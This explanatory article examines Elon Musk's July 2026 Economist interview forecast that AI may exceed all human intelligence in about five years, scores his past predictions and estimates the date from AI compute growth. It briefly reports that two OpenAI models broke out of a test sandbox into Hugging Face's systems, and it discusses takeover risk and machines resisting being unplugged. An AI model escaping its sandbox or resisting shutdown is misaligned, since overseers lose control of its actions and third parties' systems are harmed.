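# Elon Musk's July 2026 Economist interview and his prediction that AI will exceed all human intelligence in about five years

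## The interview and its setting in July 2026

In July 2026 Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, gave a long interview to the British weekly The Economist (*The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026) and made three predictions about artificial intelligence (AI). He said that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years", and called the figure his guess. He did not define the sum of human intelligence, but the natural reading is the combined intellectual capacity of all living people. When Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor-in-chief, asked if he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years, he replied "I think it is unlikely", meaning that humans probably would not be in control. He also thought "the most likely outcome" was "an age of amazing abundance", in which machines make more goods and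 services than people can use, provided that no world war or similar disaster prevents it.

Musk was surer about 2036 than about 2031. He said that in ten years he would "expect artificial intelligence to be far greater than the sum of human intelligence", then guessed that AI might draw level in about five. Not everyone who followed the interview will have noticed this difference, because The Economist published it in several forms. The ten-minute clip, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), opens with the five-year guess and omits the firmer prediction before it. Its full title refers to humans losing control in ten years, without the word "unlikely". The written article, which the Australian site The Nightly reprinted as The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, keeps the word "may" but changes "around five years" to "within five years".

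Minton Beddoes interviewed Musk on Monday 20 July at Tesla's giant factory in Texas, and The Economist published the conversation on Thursday 23 July. The full video lasts about 90 minutes and is part of The Insider, the paper's interview programme. The Economist also released a companion podcast episode, *Elon Musk’s vision for AI*, with a blurb that called this his first extended interview since SpaceX went public. According to Gizmodo's hostile account, *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*, he had cancelled an interview with CNBC earlier that month.

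Between the Monday and the Thursday, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had hacked their way out of an isolated testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Musk spoke before that disclosure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*), so his comments about risk were not a response to it.

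### What Musk controlled

Musk's forecasts were about things his own companies were building. He told Minton Beddoes to think of the economy as digital and physical intelligence. AI supplies the digital part, he said, but it "doesn't have end effectors", the hands or tools a robot uses to act on the world. Humanoid robots would supply those, and with enough of them, he said, you get a "quasi-infinite economy". Tesla was making the humanoids. SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, was developing systems for mental work such as programming. The Economist remarked in its article that his optimism suited his interests.

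By July 2026, SpaceX owned the AI laboratory SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the social network X (formerly Twitter), where Musk had some 240 million followers. It also launched rockets and ran the Starlink satellite internet service. Tesla remained a separate company. xAI had bought X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX had bought xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed for its share sale.

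SpaceX's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on Friday 12 June 2026. In Fortune, Gioino (2026) called it one of the biggest days in stock market history. SpaceX sold the shares at $135 each, which valued the company at $1.77 trillion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). They closed the first day of trading at around $161, which raised the company's value to about $2.1 trillion and made Musk a trillionaire for the first time, at least on paper (DW, 2026).

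SpaceX's valuation rose to $2.6 trillion in the days after the listing, but by the time of the interview it had fallen almost 40%, to $1.6 trillion. That was about a tenth below the valuation at which the company had sold its shares, and a fifth below the valuation at which they first traded, which is the comparison The Economist used.

The fall in SpaceX's share price did not affect Musk's control of the company. SpaceX has two main classes of shares: ordinary shares, with one vote each, and Class B shares, with ten. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board. Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and 82.4% after it, according to SiliconANGLE. When Minton Beddoes put it to him that only a vote of shares he controlled could remove him, he answered that Google's founders and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were in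 the same position. He said he needed the votes to make investments that pay off in five to ten years or more, including a base on Mars, without the market punishing him every quarter. He also said that once AI is smart enough to be in charge, "controlling companies won't really matter".

Musk spoke warmly in the interview of Anthropic, which is both a rival AI company and a very large customer of SpaceX. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, a rate of $15 billion a year, for compute, the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI models. Axios picked out the contract as one of the brighter figures in SpaceX's finances. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, and another $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

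### The models he was talking about

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Musk used the term a little more narrowly, to mean a new model that is "far more intelligent than anything that already exists". In July 2026, an Anthropic model that went by two names best fitted both descriptions.

Anthropic first showed Mythos at the start of April, only to chosen partners, including Apple and Nvidia, so that they could use it to harden their software against AI cyberattacks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. The company held Mythos back from everyone else because it was so good at finding security holes. On 9 June it released Fable 5, the first model of this class that the public could use (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 and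 Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. If a user makes a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or tries to copy the model's abilities into another model, Fable 5 passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic deliberately made these filters broad at launch, so some legitimate scientific work also went to the weaker model.

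Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode, two programming tests on which The Decoder put it well ahead of OpenAI's GPT 5.5. The payments company Stripe used it to finish a change to a 50-million-line codebase in one day. The work would have taken a full team more than two months.

Musk had already publicly conceded Anthropic's lead. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported his statement on 9 July that "No company has released a model as good as Mythos/Fable". Eleven days later he told Minton Beddoes that Fable was "still clearly the smartest model". He also thought that Anthropic had Mythos ready in February, and so must already have something much better that it could release at any time. If he was right, the best publicly available model in July was months behind the best one in existence.

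The newest arrival was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had unveiled that month. Musk judged it to be "getting quite close to Fable" and was impressed by how little compute the Chinese companies had to work with. In his account, progress in digital AI depends on chips and the electricity to run them, and is limited by whichever runs short. China is short of chips because the United States bans the export of the latest ones. Elsewhere, he said, manufacturers produce AI chips faster than new power supply comes online, which is his argument for putting data centres in orbit. He expected China to overcome its shortage by building its own lithography machines, the tools that print circuits onto chips. The Dutch firm ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced kind and is barred from selling them to China. Musk saw a "good chance" that Chinese companies would lead if they had enough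 compute.

New models were arriving almost weekly. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's own company had all released one within the past month, and Musk mentioned another that Meta had released the week before. He said he had lost track of the breakthrough announcements, which came "sometimes multiple per day".

### How the conversation ran

Minton Beddoes opened by asking what the world would be like in ten years if Musk succeeded. Musk made all three predictions in the first seven minutes, along with a fourth, that money will not matter in 2036. She pointed out that the people who had just bought his shares might disagree.

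People in the field use the term p(doom) for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends or permanently ruins humanity. Minton Beddoes reminded Musk that the year before, he had put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, and asked whether he still thought so. Musk, who had just said that the risk was "not zero", talked about the heat death of the universe, the slow cooling in which physicists expect everything to end, and gave no number. According to the summary published with the transcript of *Elon Musk on AI*, he maintained the 10 to 20% estimate, but in that exchange the figure came from Minton Beddoes.

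From about the twelfth minute, Musk and Minton Beddoes discussed how AI companies might test each other's models before release. They also talked about China and Musk's feud with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The two men had founded OpenAI together, and Musk had lost a court case over it. Shortly before the half-hour, they turned to jobs. Musk expected AI to do any job better than any person, starting with work at a computer, and Minton Beddoes spent several minutes pressing him on what people would then live on and who would pay for it. They went on to discuss control of SpaceX, then Mars. At around fifty minutes, a question about Starlink's part in the war in Ukraine led to half an hour on politics, which grew heated enough to start a public quarrel.

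Near the end, Musk said that his batting average as a forecaster was "very good" and that what he predicts does come to pass, though "maybe not exactly in the timing that I thought". The concession about timing is significant because plenty of people expect AI to overtake humanity at some point, and the date was the part Musk had added that listeners could check.

Minton Beddoes' last question was whether Musk was more confident in his AI forecasts or his political ones. He did not say. He called AI "digital superintelligence", a term for AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and then talked about the singularity. That term, borrowed from the physics of black holes, means the point after which AI causes change too fast to predict, or as Musk put it, "you don't know what's going to happen after that". He then said that civil war in Britain was probably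 20 years away and that "the AI robot singularity is 10 years away".

On Wednesday, two days after the recording and a day before its release, Musk replied to a post that listed recent advances in AI, including the Hugging Face attack. He wrote, "We are in the Singularity". On Monday he had put the Singularity about ten years away. He may have been using the word on Monday for something that also requires the robots. If not, he had changed his estimate by a decade in two days.

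## Musk's AI forecasts and warnings from 2014 to June 2026

Early in 2026, Musk declared that "we have entered the Singularity" and that 2026 was the year of it, according to a scathing article by the electric-vehicle news site Electrek (2026). His post on the Wednesday after the interview therefore repeated an earlier claim, and the ten-year estimate he gave Minton Beddoes on the Monday was the exception.

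Musk has talked publicly about machines becoming more intelligent than people since at least 2014. At first he mostly warned about it. From 2024 he also predicted dates for it every few months, and by then he had his own AI company to finance.

### The warnings

On 2 August 2014 Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, a book about AI by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he called AI humanity's biggest existential threat. Live Science's *Elon Musk* reported both remarks, and also that he, Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher had invested $40 million in Vicarious, a company trying to build an artificial brain.

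That November, Musk wrote in a comment on the website Edge that "something seriously dangerous" could happen within five years, or "10 years at most". The comment later disappeared from the site, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*.

The "pet Labrador" remark that Minton Beddoes quoted back to him comes from *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, a March 2015 episode of StarTalk, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's podcast. In it, Musk described an AI that could repeatedly rewrite its own program to make itself smarter, working around the clock on millions of computers. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If it happened, he said, "that's all she wrote", and people would be like a pet Labrador "if we're lucky". He also worried about what such a machine would try to maximise. If its goal were human happiness,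 it might decide to kill unhappy people, or to lock everyone up and inject dopamine and serotonin into their brains.

When Minton Beddoes reminded Musk of the remark in 2026, he answered that "Labradors are pretty happy creatures", though in 2015 he had used happy captives as an example of how things could go wrong.

Few people took Musk seriously at the time. Tyson's guest Bill Nye, an engineer and television presenter, suggested unplugging the machine. Tyson replied that this assumed the machine would let you. According to Motherboard, AI researchers complained that Musk's talk had a chilling effect on their work, and thought any takeover was very far off.

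Musk backed his warnings with $10 million for AI safety research, and in 2015 he helped found OpenAI. He told Minton Beddoes that he created it "as essentially a counterweight to Google", which then had "more or less a monopoly on AI". He left three years later. OpenAI says he wanted to build a competing AI company within Tesla. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, so Musk's effort to counter one leading AI company led to two more. He said that speeding up AI "wasn't really my intention".

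In a 2018 interview that Axios covered in *Elon Musk*, Musk warned that humans could end up like monkeys, which survive in small pockets of the Earth because another primate became much smarter than they were. He made nearly the same comparison in 2026, using chimpanzees instead of monkeys.

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training their most advanced systems for six months. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit to which he had given $10 million, organised it. No major laboratory stopped, and Musk incorporated a new AI company, X.AI, in Nevada the same month. When Minton Beddoes brought up the letter, Musk said he was one of "like 500 people" who signed, though more than 30,000 people eventually did.

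Musk later estimated the odds, saying at an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024 that AI was "most likely going to be great", with a chance "that could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad". He did not say how bad the outcome could be. xAI was then reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*).

In March 2025 a host of Senator Ted Cruz's podcast asked Musk how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity. According to The Singju Post's transcript (2025), Musk answered "maybe 10%" within ten years, then said the glass was "80 to 90% full", meaning about an 80% chance of extreme prosperity. Minton Beddoes took her 10 to 20% figure from this podcast. Her figure is a fair reading of the glass remark, but Musk's direct answer about annihilation was 10%.

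By July 2025 he sounded resigned. At the launch of Grok 4, xAI's new model, he said he thought superior machines would most likely be good for humanity. He had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that they would be bad, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, pointed out that the day before the launch, Grok had attacked Jews on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Late that year Musk told the podcaster Katie Miller that he had had AI nightmares "many days in a row", and that he would certainly slow AI down if he could, but he couldn't (transcript in The Singju Post).

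Over these eleven years Musk kept thinking that AI might destroy humanity, but he stopped believing he could do much about it.

### The forecasts

Musk told the New York Times in July 2020 that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. He expected things to "get unstable or weird" by then, but did not expect total disaster (The Free Press Journal, *Elon Musk*, 2020). Two years later he was more cautious, telling Jack Dorsey, a founder of Twitter, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence, would most likely exist by 2029 (Fortune, 2022).

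In 2024 he brought the date forward by about four years. In a post that March, he expected AI to be smarter than any single human in 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2029, according to The Inquirer's *Elon Musk* (2024). In April he repeated both forecasts to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and said AI would advance quickly partly because the chip shortage was easing. He defined AGI to Tangen as AI that is "smarter than the smartest human", Quartz reported. He was also trying to persuade investors to value xAI at up to $18 billion, according to *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024).

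Near the end of 2025, Musk moved his forecast for AGI to 2026. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) compared the new forecast with his answer of "Next year" when a Google product manager asked him in May 2024 how long AGI would take.

In January 2026 Musk said on the Moonshots podcast that AGI would arrive that year and that he was "confident" AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030. Fortune (2026) also reported his reasoning, which was that AI models could hold about a hundred times more intelligence per gigabyte of file size than they did. With better computers and bigger budgets as well, he expected a tenfold improvement every year for the foreseeable future. Later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said both milestones could take a year longer. In March he replied to a post on X that about three years sounded right for AI to surpass human intelligence.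 Gizchina's *Elon Musk Says AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence Within Three Years* (2026) called the remark casual.

| Said | Where | Claim | Implied date | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Edge | "Something seriously dangerous" in five years, "10 years at most" | 2019 to November 2024 | Too vague to score |
| July 2020 | New York Times | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in under five years | July 2025 | Missed |
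| May 2022 | Twitter | AGI most likely by 2029 | 2029 | Not due |
| March 2024 | X | Smarter than "any single human next year" | 2025 | Missed |
| | | Smarter than "all humans combined" | 2029 | Not due |
| April 2024 | Tangen interview | Smarter than any one human "around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| | | AGI "within two years" | April 2026 | Missed |
| | | Smarter than all humans within five years | April 2029 | Not due |
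| May 2024 | X | AGI "next year" | 2025 | Missed |
| October 2024 | Riyadh | Able to do anything a human can within a year or two | October 2026 at the latest | Missed for physical work |
| | | All humans combined "probably three years from that point" | 2028 to 2029 | Not due |
| March 2025 | Cruz podcast | Smarter than the smartest human in ten years | 2035 | Not due |
| January 2026 | Moonshots | AGI this year | End of 2026 | Open |
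| | | More intelligent than all humans combined | 2030 | Not due |
| January 2026 | Davos | Smarter than any human this year, or next year at the latest | End of 2027 | Open |
| | | Smarter than all of humanity | 2030 or 2031 | Not due |
| March 2026 | X | Surpasses human intelligence in roughly three years | 2029 | Not due |
| July 2026 | The Economist | "May exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years" | About July 2031 | Not due |

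Musk's answer on Cruz's podcast does not necessarily contradict his other forecasts, because the host had asked about life in ten years, and an AI that overtakes the smartest human in 2026 will presumably still be ahead in 2035. The answer was still oddly cautious, since less than a year earlier Musk had predicted that AI would overtake the smartest human in 2025.

### Does the date recede?

In April 2024 Musk predicted that AI would overtake all humans in five years, or by April 2029. In July 2026 he again predicted that it would take around five years, which put the new date around July 2031, later by the same 27 months that had passed since the first forecast.

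The match is partly luck, because both figures are round numbers. The dates he gave in between also varied slightly. He predicted a wait of four to five years in Riyadh and about the same on Moonshots and at Davos, so the wait never got much shorter. He also became less sure: in January he was "confident", but in July he said AI "may" exceed all human intelligence and called five years his "guess".

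By contrast, his date for AI to beat any single human has drawn closer. It was about 20 months away in April 2024 and less than 12 in January 2026, because he postponed it by only a year over those 21 months. At that rate the date would eventually arrive, which it would not if he postponed it by a month every month.

Electrek described Musk's method as "make a bold prediction, miss it, then quietly push the goalpost forward". That fits his AGI forecasts after 2024, but in the two years before, he moved the date up from 2029 to 2025 without having missed it. Other people were also shortening their forecasts after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so he was probably responding to evidence.

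### Scoring the forecasts that have come due

People disagree about when a machine counts as smarter than a person, so the table counts a forecast as failed if Musk's own statements, around the deadline or later, indicate that AI had fallen short of his prediction. This test favours Musk, because he sells AI and has little reason to understate what it can do.

The forecast from 2020 fell due in July 2025, the month Musk launched Grok 4. He called it the smartest AI in the world, and "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously". Even that claim falls well short of AI being vastly smarter than humans. In January 2026 he was still predicting AGI for later that year, so his forecasts for 2025 had failed. Three months after the forecast for April 2026 fell due, he told Minton Beddoes that AI was better than at least 90% of professional software engineers and on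 its way to 99%. By that account the best programmers were still ahead of AI, even though programming is one of the things it does best.

The Riyadh forecast is harder to judge, because "anything that a human can do" includes physical work. In July 2026 Musk agreed with Minton Beddoes's suggestion that humanoid robots could not yet do assembly jobs. No robot that could do everything a person can appeared between then and October. If he meant only mental work, it is less clear whether the forecast was wrong.

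Musk has therefore missed all six AI forecasts in the table that were precise enough to score and have come due. Five of them date from 2024 and are nearly the same forecast repeated, so it is fairer to count two misses, one from 2020 and one from 2024.

Musk's 2022 forecast prompted an offer to bet $500,000 against it, and critics who wrote about it in Fortune said he had "misled the public about how far we still have to go". In April 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that AI would not be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025. Musk does not appear to have taken either bet, but on the test used here he would have lost the second.

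### The batting average

Musk told Minton Beddoes that his batting average was "very high for a human" and that a "super majority" of what he has said is very accurate. He was defending his views on European politics, but his claim was general. Two groups have checked many of his predictions that came with dates.

Spencer Greenberg and Travis M. of Clearer Thinking, a site about reasoning and decisions, searched X, Google and an AI research tool for predictions by Musk whose deadlines had passed. They left out trivial predictions and anything Musk could simply decide to do. In *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future*, they list 43 predictions, of which seven (16%) came true on time. Two of the 17 predictions about Tesla and cars came true, as did two of the ten about SpaceX. The only prediction about AI was wrong.

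Musk posted in 2024 that he aims for the date he has a 50% chance of meeting, so half his predictions should come true early and half late. If each of the 43 predictions had a 50% chance of coming true on time, the chance of a record this bad would be about 1 in 220,000. He was far off his own target, though that figure assumes the predictions are independent, and they aren't, because one delay at Tesla can make several of them fail.

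The New York Times published a much larger count in June 2026, just before SpaceX went public. *Elon Musk Has Delivered on Few of His Hundreds of Public Business Goals* (Grind, Ewing and colleagues) examined more than 69,000 posts and public comments from 15 years and found 602 business goals with deadlines. According to NDTV, Musk met 19% on time, and 35% came late or never. Another 33% were impossible to verify, and 13% were not yet due. Excluding those last two groups, he met about 35% of his goals on time. His record also worsened, from achieving nearly three-quarters of the goals he announced in 2015 to fewer than half of those he set in 2020.

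Musk's 35% is less impressive than a 35% batting average, which would be superb in baseball, because he chooses what to predict and when, while a batter has to face whatever the pitcher throws.

Both counts have weaknesses. Greenberg and M. admit that journalists may report his misses more often than his hits, which would make the misses easier to find. They also note that 16% could be an impressive score if the predictions were hard enough. Nobody has scored other people on the same questions, so Musk's claim to do better than most is untested. Still, the counts rule out that most of his predictions come true on time.

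### Right but early

Musk half-conceded this when he allowed that his timing may be off. His defenders also say that he is right but early, and their best evidence is SpaceX. In the StarTalk interview he said that the company had never recovered a rocket stage but would probably do so within a year. SpaceX landed one that December, nine months after the episode came out. (He also gave himself a decent shot at sending a person to Mars in 11 or 12 years, which is about now.)

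Musk's record on SpaceX also looks better in the New York Times count. Of roughly 150 goals, the company completed 32% within a year of the target date, while 19% were more than a year late or never happened, according to The Daily Beast. Allowing for a year's delay, he was right about more than 60% of the goals that had a clear result.

Self-driving cars are a weaker case. More than 60 of the 602 goals concern autonomous driving or robotaxis. In 2014 Musk was confident that within a year a Tesla would drive from highway on-ramp to exit without the driver touching the controls. By June 2026 Tesla offered driverless rides in parts of Texas, but most of its cars still could not drive themselves. He may well turn out to be right about self-driving, but more than a decade later than he predicted.

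Some of his dates may have been deadlines rather than forecasts. Universe Magazine's *Chronicles of space promises* suggests that Musk uses deadlines to put pressure on his staff and partners, and that SpaceX's Dragon capsule, which first docked with the International Space Station in 2012, might have taken ten years without them. This is plausible for spacecraft, because his engineers can work harder to meet the date. It explains his AI dates much less well, because the leading AI company in July 2026 was Anthropic, whose engineers don't work for him.

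The defence of his forecasts about AI itself has improved with time. Fable 5, which did two months of a team's work for Stripe in a day, came out about five months after the end of 2025. If you count OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face as the "something seriously dangerous" of his 2014 comment, it happened about 20 months after the latest date he gave. Musk told Minton Beddoes that AI was "pretty much happening as I thought it would", and he has a good case on the direction.

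"Right but early" can excuse almost any missed prediction. Greenberg and M. excluded predictions without deadlines because such a prediction can never be false, only true or not true yet. If Musk can drop the date whenever he misses it, none of his predictions can be false either.

He also said that his forecasts suffer from a "Cassandra effect". In Greek myth, Apollo cursed Cassandra so that nobody would believe her true prophecies. In 2020 Musk had attributed the disbelief to the vanity of very smart people, who "do not think a computer can ever be as smart as they are", according to The Independent. The comparison with Cassandra fits his early warnings quite well, since Nye and many AI researchers dismissed them in 2015, but tens of thousands of people signed the pause letter in 2023.

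The Economist opened its article by comparing Musk to Cassandra, whose true prophecies nobody believed. The comparison suits his forecasts badly, because many people believed him. By 2026 he had a huge following on X, and investors had just bid up SpaceX's new shares, partly because of what he said AI would do. The Economist argued that his predictions are worth taking seriously because he is doing more than any other entrepreneur to shape the future. His influence is a reason to listen to him, but it has little to do with whether his dates are right.

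Someone who accepts the whole defence should still expect AI to pass the sum of human intelligence later than 2031. The delay is hard to estimate because Musk's rockets have tended to run a year or so late and his self-driving cars more than ten years late.

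## What it would mean for AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence

Musk was vague about what AI would have to achieve by his date, which makes it hard to judge whether the date is early or late. He guessed that AI "may exceed" the sum of human intelligence in "roughly five years" and be "far greater" than it in ten. He concluded, in The Economist's recording, that "there really won't be anything that AI can't do better than humans", except possibly being human.

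Musk did not define the sum of human intelligence or give a calculation. Even if the sum covers all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, it could mean the processing their brains do, the problems they can solve between them, or the useful thinking they actually do.

People often confuse this claim with two others that are usually easier to satisfy. One is that AI will be smarter than any single person, which Musk has always expected to happen years before AI overtakes everyone combined. The other is that AI will be better than people at every task. Exceeding the sum doesn't imply this, although Musk treated it as a consequence. AI that was brilliant at programming but worse than people at comforting patients might still exceed the sum if there were enough of it. Conversely, if an AI beat everyone at every task but the world had only enough chips to run a million copies of it, those copies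 might do less thinking than 8 billion people.

So exceeding the sum depends on how much AI there is as well as how good it is.

### The reasoning Musk gave

Musk does talk about AI in terms of quantity, as when he told Minton Beddoes that its progress depends on chips and electricity.

Musk made a more specific forecast in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Stripe's president, John Collison. *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth* (Ma, 2026) reports that he thought utilities and turbine makers could not expand fast enough for AI, and that orbit would be the cheapest place to put it within 36 months. He said that in five years SpaceX would launch more AI every year than the cumulative total on Earth. This forecast compares AI hardware in space with AI hardware on the ground, not with human intelligence.

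Musk came closest to giving a method for his forecast on the Moonshots podcast that January, when he predicted a tenfold improvement every year. But he gave neither a starting level nor a target level, and you need both to calculate a date from a growth rate.

Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) reported his prediction as "AI compute will exceed the sum of all human intelligence". Musk did not mention compute in that sentence, and he said "may", not "will". The paraphrase is a reasonable guess at what he meant, and readers can check the arithmetic behind a claim about compute.

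### Counting operations

The calculation needs an estimate of the human brain's computing power. The best-known attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI might match people. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had already made some arguments along these lines while he was a technical adviser there.

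Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He gave most weight to estimating how much computing it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do what the brain does. He also looked at parts of the brain that AI can already imitate, such as the retina, and scaled up from those. He used the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit, since physics sets a minimum on the energy some kinds of computation need. He only briefly discussed the fourth method, which starts from how much information moves around the brain.

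He measured computing power in floating point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. He found it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second would be enough to match one brain, and more likely than not that 10¹⁵ (a million billion) would be. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed at under 10%. He warned that "the science here is very far from settled".

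At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 8 billion people come to 8 × 10²⁴.

On the AI side, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts the world's AI chips in "H100-equivalents". Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do twice as many operations per second counts as two H100s. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so it guessed that about 16 million were running.

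AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, lists the H100 chip at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is twice Carlsmith's central estimate for a human brain. The 16 million H100s running at the end of 2025 could together do 3.2 × 10²² operations per second, as many as the brains of 32 million people. All human brains combined could do 250 times as many.

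If AI compute keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time it needs to catch up is:

years = doubling time × log₂(ratio)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings, which is almost exactly eight for a factor of 250. At nine months each, they would take six years from the end of 2025, so AI would pass the sum of human brains at the end of 2031. Musk's five-year prediction, for which he gave no calculation, is only five months earlier.

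### Which growth rate?

The nine-month doubling time comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which measured the computing power of the chips sold in each quarter. That has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But the calculation requires the growth rate of total installed computing power, which can differ. After a surge in sales, for instance, the installed total grows faster than sales for a while because the stock of older chips is small compared with the number of new ones.

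That seems to have happened here. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, and the total was still tripling in 2025, according to the Epoch article that counted the chips. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that growth in the total had slowed to 2.6-fold a year by the middle of 2026. That is a doubling every 8.7 months, so nine months is about right for the total too.

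Other estimates move the date by about a year. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. If that pace had lasted, AI would pass humanity in the summer of 2030. Epoch AI's longer series, which covers only Nvidia's chips, shows growth of about 2.3-fold a year from 2019. At that rate, the date would be the summer of 2032.

At Musk's own rate of tenfold growth a year, the gap would close by the spring of 2028, well before the 2030 date he gave on the same podcast. The comparison is loose, though, because his rate included better software as well as more hardware.

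Errors in the chip count matter even less. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which would shift the date by about five months. Errors in the brain figure matter much more, because each factor of ten adds or removes 3.3 doublings, or about two and a half years.

| Operations per second to match one brain | H100-equivalents needed to match 8 billion | Multiple of the number running at the end of 2025 | AI passes humanity |
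|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 40 million | 2.5 | End of 2026 |
| 10¹⁴ | 400 million | 25 | Mid-2029 |
| 10¹⁵ | 4 billion | 250 | End of 2031 |
| 10¹⁶ | 40 billion | 2,500 | Mid-2034 |
| 10¹⁷ | 400 billion | 25,000 | End of 2036 |
| 10²¹ | 4 quadrillion | 250 million | Late 2046 |

Carlsmith's plausible range runs from about now to the end of 2036. Musk's guess falls in the middle of it, but the range is ten years wide, so the two agree only loosely.

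The calculation also shows why he could be surer about 2036 than about 2031. Five more years of doubling every nine months would multiply AI compute by about 100. On the central estimate, AI would have around 70 times the processing capacity of all human brains by July 2036, which can fairly be called "far greater". AI would still be ahead even if the estimate for human brains were too low by a factor of nearly 70.

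The count can test Musk's prediction only if people agree beforehand on an estimate of the brain's computing power. If they agree on 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 4 billion H100-equivalents running by July 2031 would confirm his claim, and a total well short of that would refute it. The current trend leads to about 2.7 billion, which is probably close enough for a prediction of "around five years". Without an agreed estimate, both sides could claim to be right at any total between 40 million and 400 billion.

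### Matching large organisations

Another approach is to look at what people achieve together, rather than at their brains. Large organisations can design an airliner, run a central bank or bring a new drug through trials, which no individual can do alone. If AI had more intelligence than all of humanity, it should be able to do the thinking part of any of these jobs on its own.

Someone could test this with a contest in which an organisation with thousands of staff and a group of AI systems get the same brief, budget and deadline, and outside judges compare the results without knowing which is which. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report on a similar but very small test, which tried two leading models on Epoch AI's own staff's work. Fable 5's job for Stripe, which would have taken a team two months, is another small example. But that comparison is with a team rather than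 a large company, and Stripe's staff had chosen the task and knew what a good result looked like.

This test is better at refuting the claim than at confirming it. If AI still can't match an organisation with two million staff in July 2031, it has not matched the whole species. But matching one would show only that AI has got a small part of the way, because an organisation of that size employs just one person in 4,000. Confirming the claim would take evidence closer to the sum of human intelligence, such as AI systems achieving more in a year than all the world's drug researchers or all its software engineers, with similar results in most other fields.

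### Counting the work

The remaining option is to ask who does the world's useful thinking. AI would exceed the sum when it does more than half.

Mathematics offers an early example of how to measure this. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Tara Abrishami counts how many preprints, or papers posted before journal review, acknowledge using AI. The share in mathematics rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. In biology, 17% acknowledged using language models.

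None of these numbers measures AI's share of the work, since an author may acknowledge AI for tidying the grammar or fail to mention that it supplied the main idea. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because it requires no experiments. Still, if surveys like these showed AI doing most of the work across most professions by July 2031, Musk would have a strong case. If AI were still doing well under half, he would be wrong in the sense that probably matters most to his audience.

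Measuring AI's share by what people pay for it would understate that share, because AI is cheap. If AI did 90% of the world's accountancy at a hundredth of the price that people charge, it would receive only about 8% of the spending. Counting words would overstate AI's share, since AI can produce vast amounts of text that nobody needs.

People also do a lot of thinking outside their jobs, when they raise children, settle arguments or work out how to get an elderly parent to hospital. A test that leaves this out is much easier for AI to pass.

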